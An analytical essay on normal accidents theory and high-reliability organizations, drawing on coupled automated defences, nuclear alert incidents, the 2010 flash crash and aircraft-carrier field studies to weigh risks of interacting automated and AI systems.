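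People also fall for tricks, but Scharre argues that they have some built-in resistance. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably take it for a ruse, while the software Scharre wrote about in 2016 would carry it out. This difference is probably smaller now, since current AI models can often recognize an absurd instruction.

Keeping a system's behaviour secret makes the system harder to exploit. But if both sides do this, neither can predict how the two systems will react to each other.

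### Two tested systems, one untested combination

Suppose two rival states, A and B, run automated defences on either side of a disputed strait. Each has tested its own system thoroughly against simulated attacks. A chain of events might run as follows:

1. A's radar picks up a flock of birds, and the software classifies it as a low-flying drone. A's system switches on the radars that guide its missiles.
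2. B's sensors detect these radars, which usually come on shortly before a launch. B's system jams them and sends up armed drones.
3. A's system detects the jamming and the drones a minute after the suspected intrusion. It raises its estimate that an attack is under way and permits A's patrol drones to defend themselves.
4. A radar on B's side locks onto one of the patrol drones, and the drone destroys it.

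Only the first step contains an error. At each later step, the software follows a rule that a careful officer might have approved. But nobody designed or tested the combined system, in which B's sensors respond to A's radars and A's sensors respond to B's jamming.

The chain also makes the false alarm look confirmed. A's commanders would normally look for a second sign of attack before believing the first, and B's jamming seems to provide one. But B is jamming because of what A did, so the jamming is not independent of the original mistake. Neither side can easily see this, because A doesn't know what B detected and B doesn't know about the birds.

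A simple model shows why testing each system separately is not enough. Suppose A raises its alert by *a* levels for every level that B rises, and B raises its alert by *b* levels for every level that A rises. A disturbance that goes once around the loop is multiplied by *ab*, which corresponds to R in the growth formula. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.6, *ab* is 0.9 and the disturbance gradually dies out. If B then installs new software that raises *b* to 0.8, *ab* becomes 1.2 and the disturbance grows, even though A has not changed. B's own tests might still show a restrained system, because B reacts less than proportionately, so somebody would have to know both *a* and *b* to discover the danger.

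Real forces would respond less smoothly than this. They might ignore small disturbances, then jump several levels once the disturbances pass a threshold. This would make their interaction harder to predict, because many harmless encounters could precede a dangerous one.

Engineers had a related problem in the 1970s and 1980s with adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves to the equipment they run. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how some of these controllers worked steadily for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate and then settled down again. Designers could not predict this "bursting" because it appeared only when the controller was running the real equipment. They could study that equipment afterward, but a military cannot test its systems together with a rival's air defences.

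Requiring a person to approve the first shot could break the chain at step 4. But Scharre thinks commanders might prefer fully autonomous drones for patrols in a crisis, because they can react quickly and defend themselves when an enemy jams their communications. He warns that sending them could amount to delegating the decision to start hostilities.

### Bracken's coupled nuclear alerts

Bracken made a similar argument about nuclear forces before AI played much part in them. He thought that American and Soviet forces had in some respects combined into "a single gigantic nuclear system". Each side's sensors quickly detected any threatening move by the other, and its commanders had to take precautions even if the meaning of the move was unclear. Each side could also monitor the other's warning and intelligence systems. Bracken feared that these connections could cause the two sides' alerts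 to reinforce each other, with each side seeing its own moves as precautions and the other's as threats.

His model was the outbreak of the First World War. He writes that there were no accidents in the usual sense in the summer of 1914, because the armies' mobilization plans worked as intended. Each mobilization triggered others, and political leaders lost control of the process. This does not quite fit Perrow's definition of a system accident, which requires several failures to interact. Opposing systems may be able to produce a disaster even if no part of either one fails.

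In Bracken's example from the nuclear age, American and Soviet forces reacted to each other, but the reaction died out after one exchange. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast, from which they could have hit bomber bases and Washington with very little warning. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually sent the aircraft to other airfields, partly to let the Soviets know that it had noticed. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this almost immediately, and the submarines soon withdrew.

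Bracken would reply that this was peacetime. On a full alert, headquarters receive far more reports, and commanders remove some of the checks that normally keep reactions small. He expected the two forces to become more tightly coupled as the alert level rose, so a good peacetime record would be of little use in predicting how they would behave in a crisis. This seems plausible but is hard to test, because crises with both forces on high alert have been very rare.

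If Bracken is right, Perrow's doubts about applying the theory to loose networks matter less here, because two rival forces may be a loose network on most days but become much more like a single system during a crisis. Bracken extends the idea to today's larger number of nuclear states in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2020). He sees their national systems as parts of a global one, but concedes that nobody yet knows how this global system behaves.

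### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Finance provides a well-documented case of automated systems with different owners reacting to each other. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' share prices, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash* that the index regained essentially all of this in the next 15 minutes, and that no fundamental news could explain the movement.

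The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a separate paper with the same main title, reproduces much of the report's account. That account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was then worth about $50,000.

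At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The market was already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Scharre notes that a sale like this would normally have taken several hours, but the program completed it in 20 minutes.

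High-frequency traders, whose programs rapidly buy and resell, took some of the first contracts, along with other intermediaries and longer-term investors. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought futures while selling shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. But the intermediaries could not absorb a sale this large. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders were selling too, and the futures price fell by about 3 percent, according to the passages of the official report in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

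The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total volume, but on balance they bought only about 200. The official report calls this a "hot potato" effect. By these figures, the whole market was trading more than 3,500 contracts a second, compared with an average of about 99 over the previous three days.

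The mutual fund's program sold in proportion to this volume. A contract traded five times counted five times, even if no buyer kept it. The program's rule therefore required faster selling just as real demand was running out. Neither the fund nor the high-frequency traders had designed this feedback loop, and neither could see the other's code.

By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. The price fell by 12.75 points, a little over 1 percent, in about half a second. The last six points of that drop came in about five milliseconds, as the falling price triggered stop orders, standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level.

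Nobody could have reacted in five milliseconds, but the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had a safeguard that automatically paused trading whenever a cascade of stop orders would have moved the E-mini's price by more than six points. During the five-second pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a new starting price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

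By 2:45 the mutual fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts, so it must have sold most of the rest while the market was recovering. Heavy selling alone evidently could not keep prices falling. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with bringing in the orders that led to the rally. The timing supports this, but the company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause.

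Some stocks kept falling after the pause, even when futures prices had begun to recover. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the regulators found two liquidity crises, meaning shortages of willing buyers, one in the futures and the other in individual stocks. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

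### The dispute over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues used account-level records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to 6 to compare, second by second, how traders' holdings changed with the price. For high-frequency traders, this relationship was about the same during the fall on May 6 as on the previous three days. It did change for slower market makers, some of whom seem to have left the market. The fastest programs apparently behaved as usual, and this did not stabilize the market. These are statistical associations, and Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that they are causal. The official account of the futures market drew on an early version of this analysis, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

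Other researchers questioned the mutual fund's role. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never submitted orders for immediate sale at the market price, but a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders were. Easley and colleagues found abnormal trading patterns hours before the crash, so the market may already have been fragile when the fund began its large sale.

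In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders with the intent to cancel them. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price, where they would push prices down but rarely be filled. On the day of the crash, they made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini market. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

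But Sarao cancelled these orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues, who studied the trading millisecond by millisecond, thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash (Fortune, 2016). They blamed the state of the market and the way the large sale was carried out, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. Sarao's admission is also weaker evidence than a measurement because it was part of a legal settlement. He could still have helped to make the market fragile in the preceding hours, so the two positions are less opposed than they seem. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded in his 2010 statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

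Investigators had complete trading records and years to study them, but they still disagreed about whether accident or deception was to blame. A commander whose systems had just exchanged fire with an enemy's would have to judge within minutes whether the enemy intended the exchange.

### Later price shocks

Prices also moved suddenly in US government bonds on October 15, 2014. Kirilenko and colleagues cite this episode and suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal". After the 2010 crash, regulators introduced further automatic halts, known as circuit breakers. The first version, described in PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, stopped trading in an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent or more within five minutes.

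According to Scharre, a handful of circuit breakers tripped on an average trading day by 2016, and more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Abrupt price movements therefore remained common, but the counts do not measure how often programs trigger each other, because a halt can follow either real news or a feedback loop between programs. The counts suggest that a market can have many local shocks without a general collapse, at least when somebody can halt trading.

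### How far the comparison with war holds

Scharre points out that war has no equivalent of the regulators who can halt trading in a market. The 2010 pause applied to everyone in the E-mini market at the same moment, so no trader was disadvantaged by stopping. An army that pauses while its enemy keeps fighting may lose the battle as a result. Rivals could agree on a halt in advance, but each would have to trust the other to keep to it.

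The five-second pause also relied on outsiders with a reason to step in. Low prices attract buyers, who make money if the market recovers. A military crisis has no obvious equivalent to these buyers. An ally that steps in may make the other side feel more threatened, and a mediator needs much longer than five seconds.

Exchanges could also undo much of the damage. They later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades they judged erroneous, PLANSPONSOR reports. A government can apologize for a mistaken attack and pay compensation, but it can't bring back the dead, and its opponent may already have retaliated.

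These differences make an automated conflict look more dangerous than an automated market, but opposing forces interact less often than trading programs do. Trading programs operate continuously on the same exchange, and every trade changes a price that all of them can read. Most armed forces are far apart, see each other imperfectly and need minutes or hours to move ships and aircraft. In the 1978 submarine episode, each side made one move before the matter ended. Fewer and slower interactions make a loop less likely to start and give people more opportunity to interrupt it.

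This protection is weaker where both sides' machines are already in contact. Jammers and radars respond to each other at electronic speed, and so can missile defences and drones operating close together. Infrequent contact also gives militaries less to learn from. Regulators can study thousands of halts and adjust their rules, while a military may not see how its system reacts to a rival's until a crisis has begun.

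### AI systems that react to each other

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy apply Perrow's theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. They argue that AI systems are already highly complex and will become tightly coupled as different algorithms begin to interact directly, after which a normal accident is only a matter of time. This argument is as hard to refute as Perrow's own. They also assume that direct interaction produces tight coupling, but the E-mini pause showed that designers can put slack between programs that interact very quickly if somebody controls the place where they meet.

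Williams and Yampolskiy think autonomous weapons make normal accidents more dangerous because of the harm they can do, not because they fail in new ways. This is probably right about a single weapon, whose faults are much like those of other software. But it seems to underrate the danger of interactions between opposing systems, since a feedback loop between them can do harm even when neither has a fault.

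Evidence of such loops outside finance is thin. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed a public database that then held 92 AI incidents and described one in which rival automated systems worked against each other. Bots that edited Wikipedia kept making competing changes on behalf of their creators. They did little damage because Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page and an editor can restore one with a few clicks. By 2025 the database had more than 1,000 entries (Grey and Segerie, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). Much of that growth may come from wider use of AI and better reporting, and the total does not show how many incidents involved systems reacting to each other.

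## How high-reliability organizations contain errors

At Knight Capital, a second technician could have found the faulty server before the firm lost any money. High-reliability theorists study organizations whose staff routinely make that kind of check. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose own conclusions were closer to Perrow's, wrote that these theorists have no "naive belief" in human rationality (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). If the theorists are right, complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but good organization can keep them very rare.

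### The Berkeley field studies

La Porte, Roberts and Gene Rochlin began the field studies at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. While Perrow had worked backward from accidents, the Berkeley group looked for organizations that could easily have had disasters but hadn't, and watched them work. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were little use at first because researchers didn't yet know enough about these organizations to ask the right questions.

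The group studied American air traffic control, parts of a Californian power company and the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe the work at sea in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. They followed two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under a total of four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea.

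La Porte and Paula Consolini gave the best-known figures in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991). American controllers handled aircraft more than 75 million times a year without a collision between aircraft under radar control. Several controllers handle each flight, so it probably counts more than once. Even so, this is a strong record. If the true rate had been one collision in 25 million handlings, the chance of a year with none would have been only about 5 percent.

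On the carriers, aircraft landed 50 to 60 seconds apart, each catching a cable stretched across the deck. La Porte and Consolini reported over 16,000 of these landings in a six-month deployment. Aircraft touched each other about once in 7,000 moves around the deck. The number of landings may be unusually high, because Rochlin and colleagues put a normal deployment at 8,000 to 10,000.

Collisions are hard to avoid on an aircraft carrier's flight deck. One of the researchers tried arranging aircraft on the ship's planning model and jammed the deck so badly that, in a real operation, the crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard. About half the officers also leave each year, and almost everyone aboard has changed after 40 months. The deck's safety therefore can't depend on the same people working together for years, as it might in air traffic control, where turnover is low.

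### Three modes of authority

La Porte and Consolini describe three modes of working, and people move between them as conditions change.

In the routine mode, the organization looks like any bureaucracy. People follow written procedures, and those of higher rank make the decisions.

When traffic gets heavy, the organization moves into a high-tempo mode. Authority passes to whoever has the skill and information for the problem, regardless of rank. Supervisors mostly watch and, as Roberts puts it, intervene only when they see something about to go wrong. In air traffic control, extra controllers join the one at the screen and watch the same aircraft.

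The extra watchers help because the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the traffic. Ten aircraft in a sector make 45 pairs that could come into conflict, and 20 make 190. If a controller overlooks the same share of conflicts as before, about four times as many will go unnoticed. A second watcher who independently notices three-quarters of the conflicts the first one misses would roughly cancel the increase.

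In the emergency mode, people follow a response they have practised for that kind of emergency, with duties assigned in advance. Controllers can, for example, tell aircraft to circle at assigned heights. Aircraft can't stop in the air, but circling has nearly the same effect. This buffer gives controllers several minutes to sort out a problem that would otherwise get worse every second.

### Checks on the flight deck

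Rochlin and colleagues describe in the most detail how the crew sets the arresting gear. Four engines below deck control the cables, and the crew must set each one for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. The cable can tear the hook off the aircraft if the setting is too heavy, and the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea if it is too light.

Separate teams in different compartments set the four engines by hand. People in two other places repeat the settings aloud, and up to a dozen people may be listening. Suppose three of these people each miss a wrong setting one time in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a million. But if they all heard the same wrong aircraft type announced, they will all miss it. The Navy's layout accounts for this common-mode failure. All four engines should be wrong at once only if the mistake comes from the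 control tower, which has further checks.

Experienced crew members recalled six or seven serious setting errors in the whole fleet over 20 years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues estimate that about one setting in a million is wrong, goes uncorrected and has serious consequences. With four settings per landing, that is one such error every 250,000 landings. The Enterprise made its 250,000th landing while the researchers were aboard, and it had no record of losing an aircraft this way. A ship with average risk would have had about a 37 percent chance of the same record, so the Enterprise may have been no better than the rest of the fleet.

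The estimate rests on memory. The Navy also kept no record of wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody knows how many errors the extra listeners caught. The listeners may have caught hundreds, or the teams below deck may have made very few. This gap matters because the theory credits the checks with the safety record.

Rochlin and colleagues report that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has "not only the authority but the obligation" to suspend flight operations when something looks wrong. Superiors may criticize the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor for being mistaken, and they often publicly praise one who was right. This makes sense because delaying a landing unnecessarily is much less harmful than missing a hazard that could destroy an aircraft and kill its crew.

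On an aircraft carrier, officers from many units meet or phone each other every evening to negotiate the next day's flights. Each officer resists demands that would endanger their own unit, and a senior officer gives a direct order only if they cannot agree. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) reports that Roberts counted this bargaining among the ways a carrier counters tight coupling. To counter complexity, she listed continuous training, jobs designed to keep functions separate, and direct sources of information. The crew at Three Mile Island had no direct source of information about the relief valve's position.

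### The five principles

Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later reduced these findings to five habits, which together they called mindfulness. Dekker and colleagues explain them roughly as follows:

- Preoccupation with failure means treating a near miss as evidence of danger, and looking for the same weakness elsewhere. People in such organizations "assume that each day will be a bad day", in the words of Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*. By this standard, the relief valve's earlier failures elsewhere were a warning to Three Mile Island and every other plant that used it.
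- Reluctance to simplify means distrusting the first convenient explanation. On a carrier, newly arrived officers question the standard procedures and veteran petty officers defend them, so the crew keeps re-examining both. The Three Mile Island crew simplified when they put the hot drain pipe down to an old leak.
- Sensitivity to operations means keeping a shared picture of what is happening now. During a landing, people talk constantly over several channels. Experienced crew members hardly follow the words, but they react almost instantly to anything that doesn't fit the routine.
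- Commitment to resilience means preparing to recover from errors that nobody foresaw. Carrier crews still logged radar data with grease pencils in the 1980s. Dekker and colleagues report that mixing old and new equipment in this way let some organizations keep working without electricity, and kept operators in practice.
- Deference to expertise means letting the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. New officers on a carrier depend on petty officers with long service in one specialty, and have to learn the details of the job from them.

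It is hard to test whether these habits prevent accidents, because an investigator can usually find some simplification or ignored warning before an accident, and some vigilance in an organization that has had no accidents. Dulac and colleagues add that engineers already use formal hazard analysis to anticipate failures, and do so more thoroughly than people who learn from stories and simulations. That seems fair for equipment faults but less convincing for a flight deck, where Rochlin and colleagues found that no one knew every task or the order in which the tasks had to happen.

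### An answer to Perrow's dilemma

An organization can avoid Perrow's dilemma between central control and local discretion by switching between three modes. It can run centrally most of the time, hand decisions to the people nearest the problem when the pace rises, and use rehearsed responses in an emergency.

Weick argued that an organization can be centralized and decentralized at the same time. Leaders exert control beforehand, through training and shared habits, so a sailor who has to act alone will do much what the captain would have ordered. Weick also thought that people must become more varied as their technology becomes more complex, according to the summary of his 1987 paper in AHRQ PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019). A varied group is more likely to include somebody who recognizes an unusual problem.

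Three Mile Island shows where this solution can fail. By Weick's description, the operators were centralized and decentralized at once when they applied the rule against filling the pressurizer, but the rule was wrong for that accident. A carrier's rule works better because it doesn't depend on the diagnosis. Whether the deck is blocked or the cable setting is wrong, the right response is to send the aircraft around. So the high-reliability theorists seem to have solved Perrow's dilemma for systems in which one simple action is safe whatever has gone wrong, but not for those in which someone must find the cause in time to choose the right action.

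Leveson and colleagues point out that operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure, and sometimes caused them that way. Usually nobody can tell which it will be until afterward. Operators therefore need to know the state of the whole system before they can safely depart from the rules, unless its designers have kept its parts separate enough that local decisions have only local effects.

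### Whether the systems were tightly coupled

Leveson and colleagues think the Berkeley group misclassified air traffic control, because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled. If one aircraft is five miles behind another and gains a mile a minute, a controller has up to five minutes to notice. If the two were flying head-on at 500 miles an hour each, they would cover the same five miles in 18 seconds, which is one reason to keep opposing traffic on separate routes and at separate heights.

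Dulac and colleagues conclude that a simple, loosely coupled system with a good record supports Perrow. In a note to their carrier paper, the Berkeley researchers Rochlin and colleagues had already conceded that controllers "deliberately stay far away from the edge" and that the five-mile rule errs on the side of safety. But an organization has to preserve such a margin against airlines and passengers who want more flights, and a badly run one might let it shrink. Good organization can therefore explain why the slack is still there, but this doesn't show that organization can replace slack.

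Aircraft carriers are a better test than air traffic control because they have less slack. Their landings are less than a minute apart, and Rochlin and colleagues considered them the most extreme operation they had studied. However, Dulac and colleagues say, without giving figures, that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other high-risk activities. Refuting Perrow would require a clear example of a complex, tightly coupled system with almost no accidents. If Dulac and colleagues are right, neither case is one, because air traffic control has a lot of slack and carriers have a less impressive safety record than air traffic control's excellent one.

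The definition of high reliability is also disputed. In 1990 Roberts proposed that an organization qualifies if, on tens of thousands of occasions, it could have failed catastrophically but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organization would meet this test. A plant that could explode at any second has 86,400 chances a day, so it could explode daily and still qualify. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period. According to Dekker and colleagues, the Berkeley group did use relative measures, such as collisions per aircraft movement, so the objection applies more to Roberts's wording than to the group's research.

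### Safe ways to stop

Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor's right to halt a landing, which looks like decentralized control under extreme time pressure, doesn't include the right to order an aircraft to land in spite of a warning. The sailor can only send the aircraft back to open sky, where there is usually little other traffic. This is safe enough that the sailor doesn't need to know what the rest of the fleet is doing.

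Breaking off a landing can create a new hazard at a busy airport. Leveson and colleagues describe near misses in which a pilot did this and came too close to an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. The pilots had good reason to break off, but couldn't see the whole situation. The airport needed different landing and takeoff procedures, or a different layout, because better judgment in the cockpit would not have fixed the problem.

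The Berkeley researchers also found a broader rule that anyone who notices a problem owns it until they solve it or somebody else takes over. Dulac and colleagues think this is safe only in loosely coupled systems, because in others one person's sensible repair can disrupt another part of the system. At Knight, staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from seven working servers, which made it worse.

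### Peacetime and war

The Berkeley researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime. Leveson and colleagues argue that safety hardly competed with other goals then, because the purpose of a training flight was to launch and recover aircraft safely. The captain could cancel flights in bad weather. In a war, the captain also has to deliver attacks on schedule, and cancelling a flight may leave other forces without support.

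Dulac and colleagues support this with two accidents that are poor examples of it. In one, the Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock, but this happened off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues connect the accident with a demanding exercise. In the other, the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, but the Vincennes was a cruiser, not a carrier. Dulac and colleagues also admit that they found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war.

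Rochlin and colleagues in the Berkeley group accepted the general point, writing that in wartime "the trade-off point between safety and effectiveness moves". They also saw that a little pressure was enough to raise the risk. One carrier's training period was cut by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise. They got through it, but the danger to people and equipment was visibly higher. The researchers added that naval officers are reluctant to admit they aren't ready until long after they should.

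The grounding also shows that reliability in one unit may not extend to another. The ship had never lost an aircraft through a wrong cable setting, but it ran onto a charted rock. Roberts had said that the navigation bridge, which works by more formal rules than the flight deck, would benefit from the deck's practice of letting anyone call a halt. One accident can't prove her right, but it fits her theory at least as well as her critics' objection.

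Leveson and colleagues found one organization, the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, that puts safety first without compromise. The program aims to stop submarines from flooding, and in 45 years the Navy had not lost a submarine in it through hull failure. The researchers admire the program but note that flooding destroys the mission along with the ship, so commanders have little reason to accept the risk.

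### Stable technology and many years of practice

La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in high-reliability organizations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and have relatively stable technical processes. Leveson and colleagues replied that full knowledge rules out interactive complexity by definition, and that most hazardous systems are never that well understood. The Space Shuttle had about 4,000 critical components, and NASA flew it with more than 3,000 waivers, each allowing a flight despite an unresolved problem. NASA engineers spent two decades studying the foam that broke off the fuel tank without fully understanding it.

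Carriers may have been less simple than this exchange suggests. When a computer system installed on the Carl Vinson required a nearly complete description of the ship's operations, the crew found it close to impossible to provide one. They understood the machinery well, but no one understood the whole organization. Carrier crews also had to adapt to major changes after 1946, as jets replaced propeller aircraft and the Navy rebuilt its flight decks at an angle. Rochlin and colleagues stress that no books explained how to fit the new equipment into old routines, and that crews learned at sea.

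This reply to the charge of stability is awkward because learning at sea involved many accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954, more than two a day, during the change to jets, and seven in 2015. Both figures cover naval aircraft in general, and neither is adjusted for how much the Navy flew. Still, much of the knowledge that the Berkeley group admired probably came from accidents. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy's written flight procedures "the book of historical errors", and Roberts agrees that all the organizations took many years to reach the standard she saw.

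Users have no such period when military software changes every few weeks, or when a weapon first interacts with a rival's system during a crisis.

### Choosing successes to study

Finally, Leveson and colleagues object to the choice of cases. If researchers visit only organizations with good records and find cross-checks and constant training, they can't tell whether these practices caused the good records, because organizations with bad records may have them too. A proper comparison would include similar organizations that failed.

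Roberts concedes that most research on high-reliability organizations still begins by picking organizations that the researchers believe to be reliable. She also acknowledges that the research group studied parts of organizations, such as flight operations, and knew little about their history, so some of the practices it recorded may have served no purpose. According to Dekker and colleagues, La Porte cautioned in 1996 that the traits of high-reliability organizations might be necessary but not sufficient, and that other organizations shouldn't simply copy them.

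Three cases cannot establish even that these practices are necessary. They show that people can do dangerous work at high speed with a better record than one would expect from Perrow's theory, but they are suggestive evidence at best for any particular practice. The shortened training period on one carrier may be the most useful observation, because the researchers saw what happened when a practice was missing.

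### Reliability and safety

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a part does what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. Leveson and colleagues argue that the Berkeley group and Perrow both confuse the two, since both tend to assume that accidents begin when something fails.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999 although every part worked as specified. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated that signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Checking each part more carefully would not have helped, because the mistake lay in how the parts fitted together. The same can happen with human decisions. Leveson and colleagues cite the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium,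 where the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo and the timetable each made choices that were reasonable from their own point of view.

A system can also be safe and unreliable. A chemical plant that never operates is unreliable, but it will not poison anyone. Dulac and colleagues call an operator who prevents an explosion by breaking a bad rule "unreliable but safe". Safety and reliability often conflict, too. An aircraft carrier would have fewer accidents if it landed aircraft more slowly, in perfect weather and with only its best pilots, but it would no longer train people for war.

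Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "reliability". Weick used the word to mean that people keep noticing and interpreting events in the same careful way while their actions change with the circumstances, so an operator who sensibly breaks a rule is reliable in his sense. Dekker and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the Berkeley school, accept that safety and reliability differ and say that the label "high reliability" fitted the findings less and less well. They take the findings to show that people create safety by continually preparing for surprise.

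This answers the criticism for operators, but not for the Mars example, where the error had been in the design since before launch and no operator could have stepped in. An alert crew can compensate for a bad design only if the design lets them see the problem and leaves them time to act.

### Conditions for the practices to work

Between them, the Berkeley researchers and their critics identify most of what these practices need. Anyone can check a system against the following conditions:

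- The people who run the system understand its technology almost completely, and it changes slowly enough for them to keep up.
- They have done the task many thousands of times, in realistic conditions, and could afford the failures from which they learned.
- Somebody can see that something is wrong, even without knowing why.
- That person may stop the process without permission, and superiors don't punish false alarms.
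- Stopping leads to a state that is safe whatever the cause, and creates no new danger nearby.
- The stop takes effect before the error causes further harm, so correction time is shorter than propagation time.
- Stopping costs little, so safety seldom conflicts with the purpose of the work.
- The people who check each other don't all rely on the same information, and more of them can join when the load rises.

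An aircraft carrier in peacetime meets nearly all of these conditions during a landing. In war it still has a trained crew and familiar equipment, but stopping operations has more serious consequences.

Knight Capital had several chances to contain its error that it failed to use. Disconnecting the router would have been safe and fairly cheap, and better management could have supplied the missing procedure. The problem at Three Mile Island was harder because the core still needed cooling after the reactor shut down, and the crew had no single action that would be safe whichever valve had failed. More vigilance might have helped them find the open valve sooner, but they could not have stopped the heat by signaling a halt, as a sailor can wave off a landing on an aircraft carrier.

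## Tests of the two theories on nuclear alerts and industrial records

Perrow started from an accident and the Berkeley group from good safety records, so each side worked mostly with cases that suited its theory. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested both theories on a case that neither side had studied closely, the American military's control of nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

He regarded this as a hard test for Perrow. No nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident, and the military had much of what high-reliability theorists recommend, including strict discipline, constant training and an obvious reason to care about safety. Sagan himself had expected high-reliability theory to do better. Borrie, in *A Limit to Safety*, reproduces the book's list of what each theory predicts. The main differences are these:

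| | High-reliability theory | Normal accidents theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as a goal | Leaders put it first | It competes with other goals |
| Backups | They make the whole more reliable than its parts | They add hidden interactions and encourage people to take risks |
| Training | Constant practice keeps operations safe | Nobody can train for a situation they haven't imagined |
| Learning | People learn from errors and simulations | People avoid blame, report badly and rewrite history |

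Nuclear forces are tightly coupled on purpose. A Soviet missile could reach the United States in about 30 minutes (Toton and Scouras, 2019, *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*) and might destroy any bomber still on the ground. Commanders therefore wanted weapons they could use within minutes but would never use by mistake. Borrie cites Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who found that measures serving one of these aims tended to work against the other, especially in a crisis.

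### Three incidents in 1962

On the morning of October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a nuclear attack. They expected a missile to land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) puts their report just before 9:00, so headquarters had only a few minutes. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. Other radars that should have covered the same area were not operating, and the office that normally told the operators about passing satellites was busy with other crisis work.

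This fits Perrow's description of a system accident well, except that it caused no damage. No safeguard corrected the error in time. Headquarters learned that the alarm was false when 9:02 passed and nothing exploded in Florida. The only buffer was that nobody had yet acted on the warning, and a force able to retaliate within two minutes would not have had that buffer.

Two days earlier, at four in the morning, the Air Force had launched an Atlas missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The test had been planned before the crisis, and nobody had cancelled it, although crews were fitting nuclear warheads to the missiles on nearby pads. Leaders in Washington didn't know about the launch. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) points out that Moscow had no warning satellite in orbit at the time. That missing connection between the two sides, which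 no one had planned as a safety measure, probably prevented a Soviet reaction.

The coupling was much looser in an incident that August. The crew of a B-52 bomber carrying at least three thermonuclear weapons made a navigation error over Alaska and flew about 1,300 miles on the wrong course. They were within 300 miles of Soviet airspace when a radar controller in Alaska noticed and radioed a correction. At a typical B-52 speed of 500 miles an hour, the bomber had been off course for more than two and a half hours and was still 36 minutes from the border. The human check worked in time, although Soviet fighters could already have reached the bomber.

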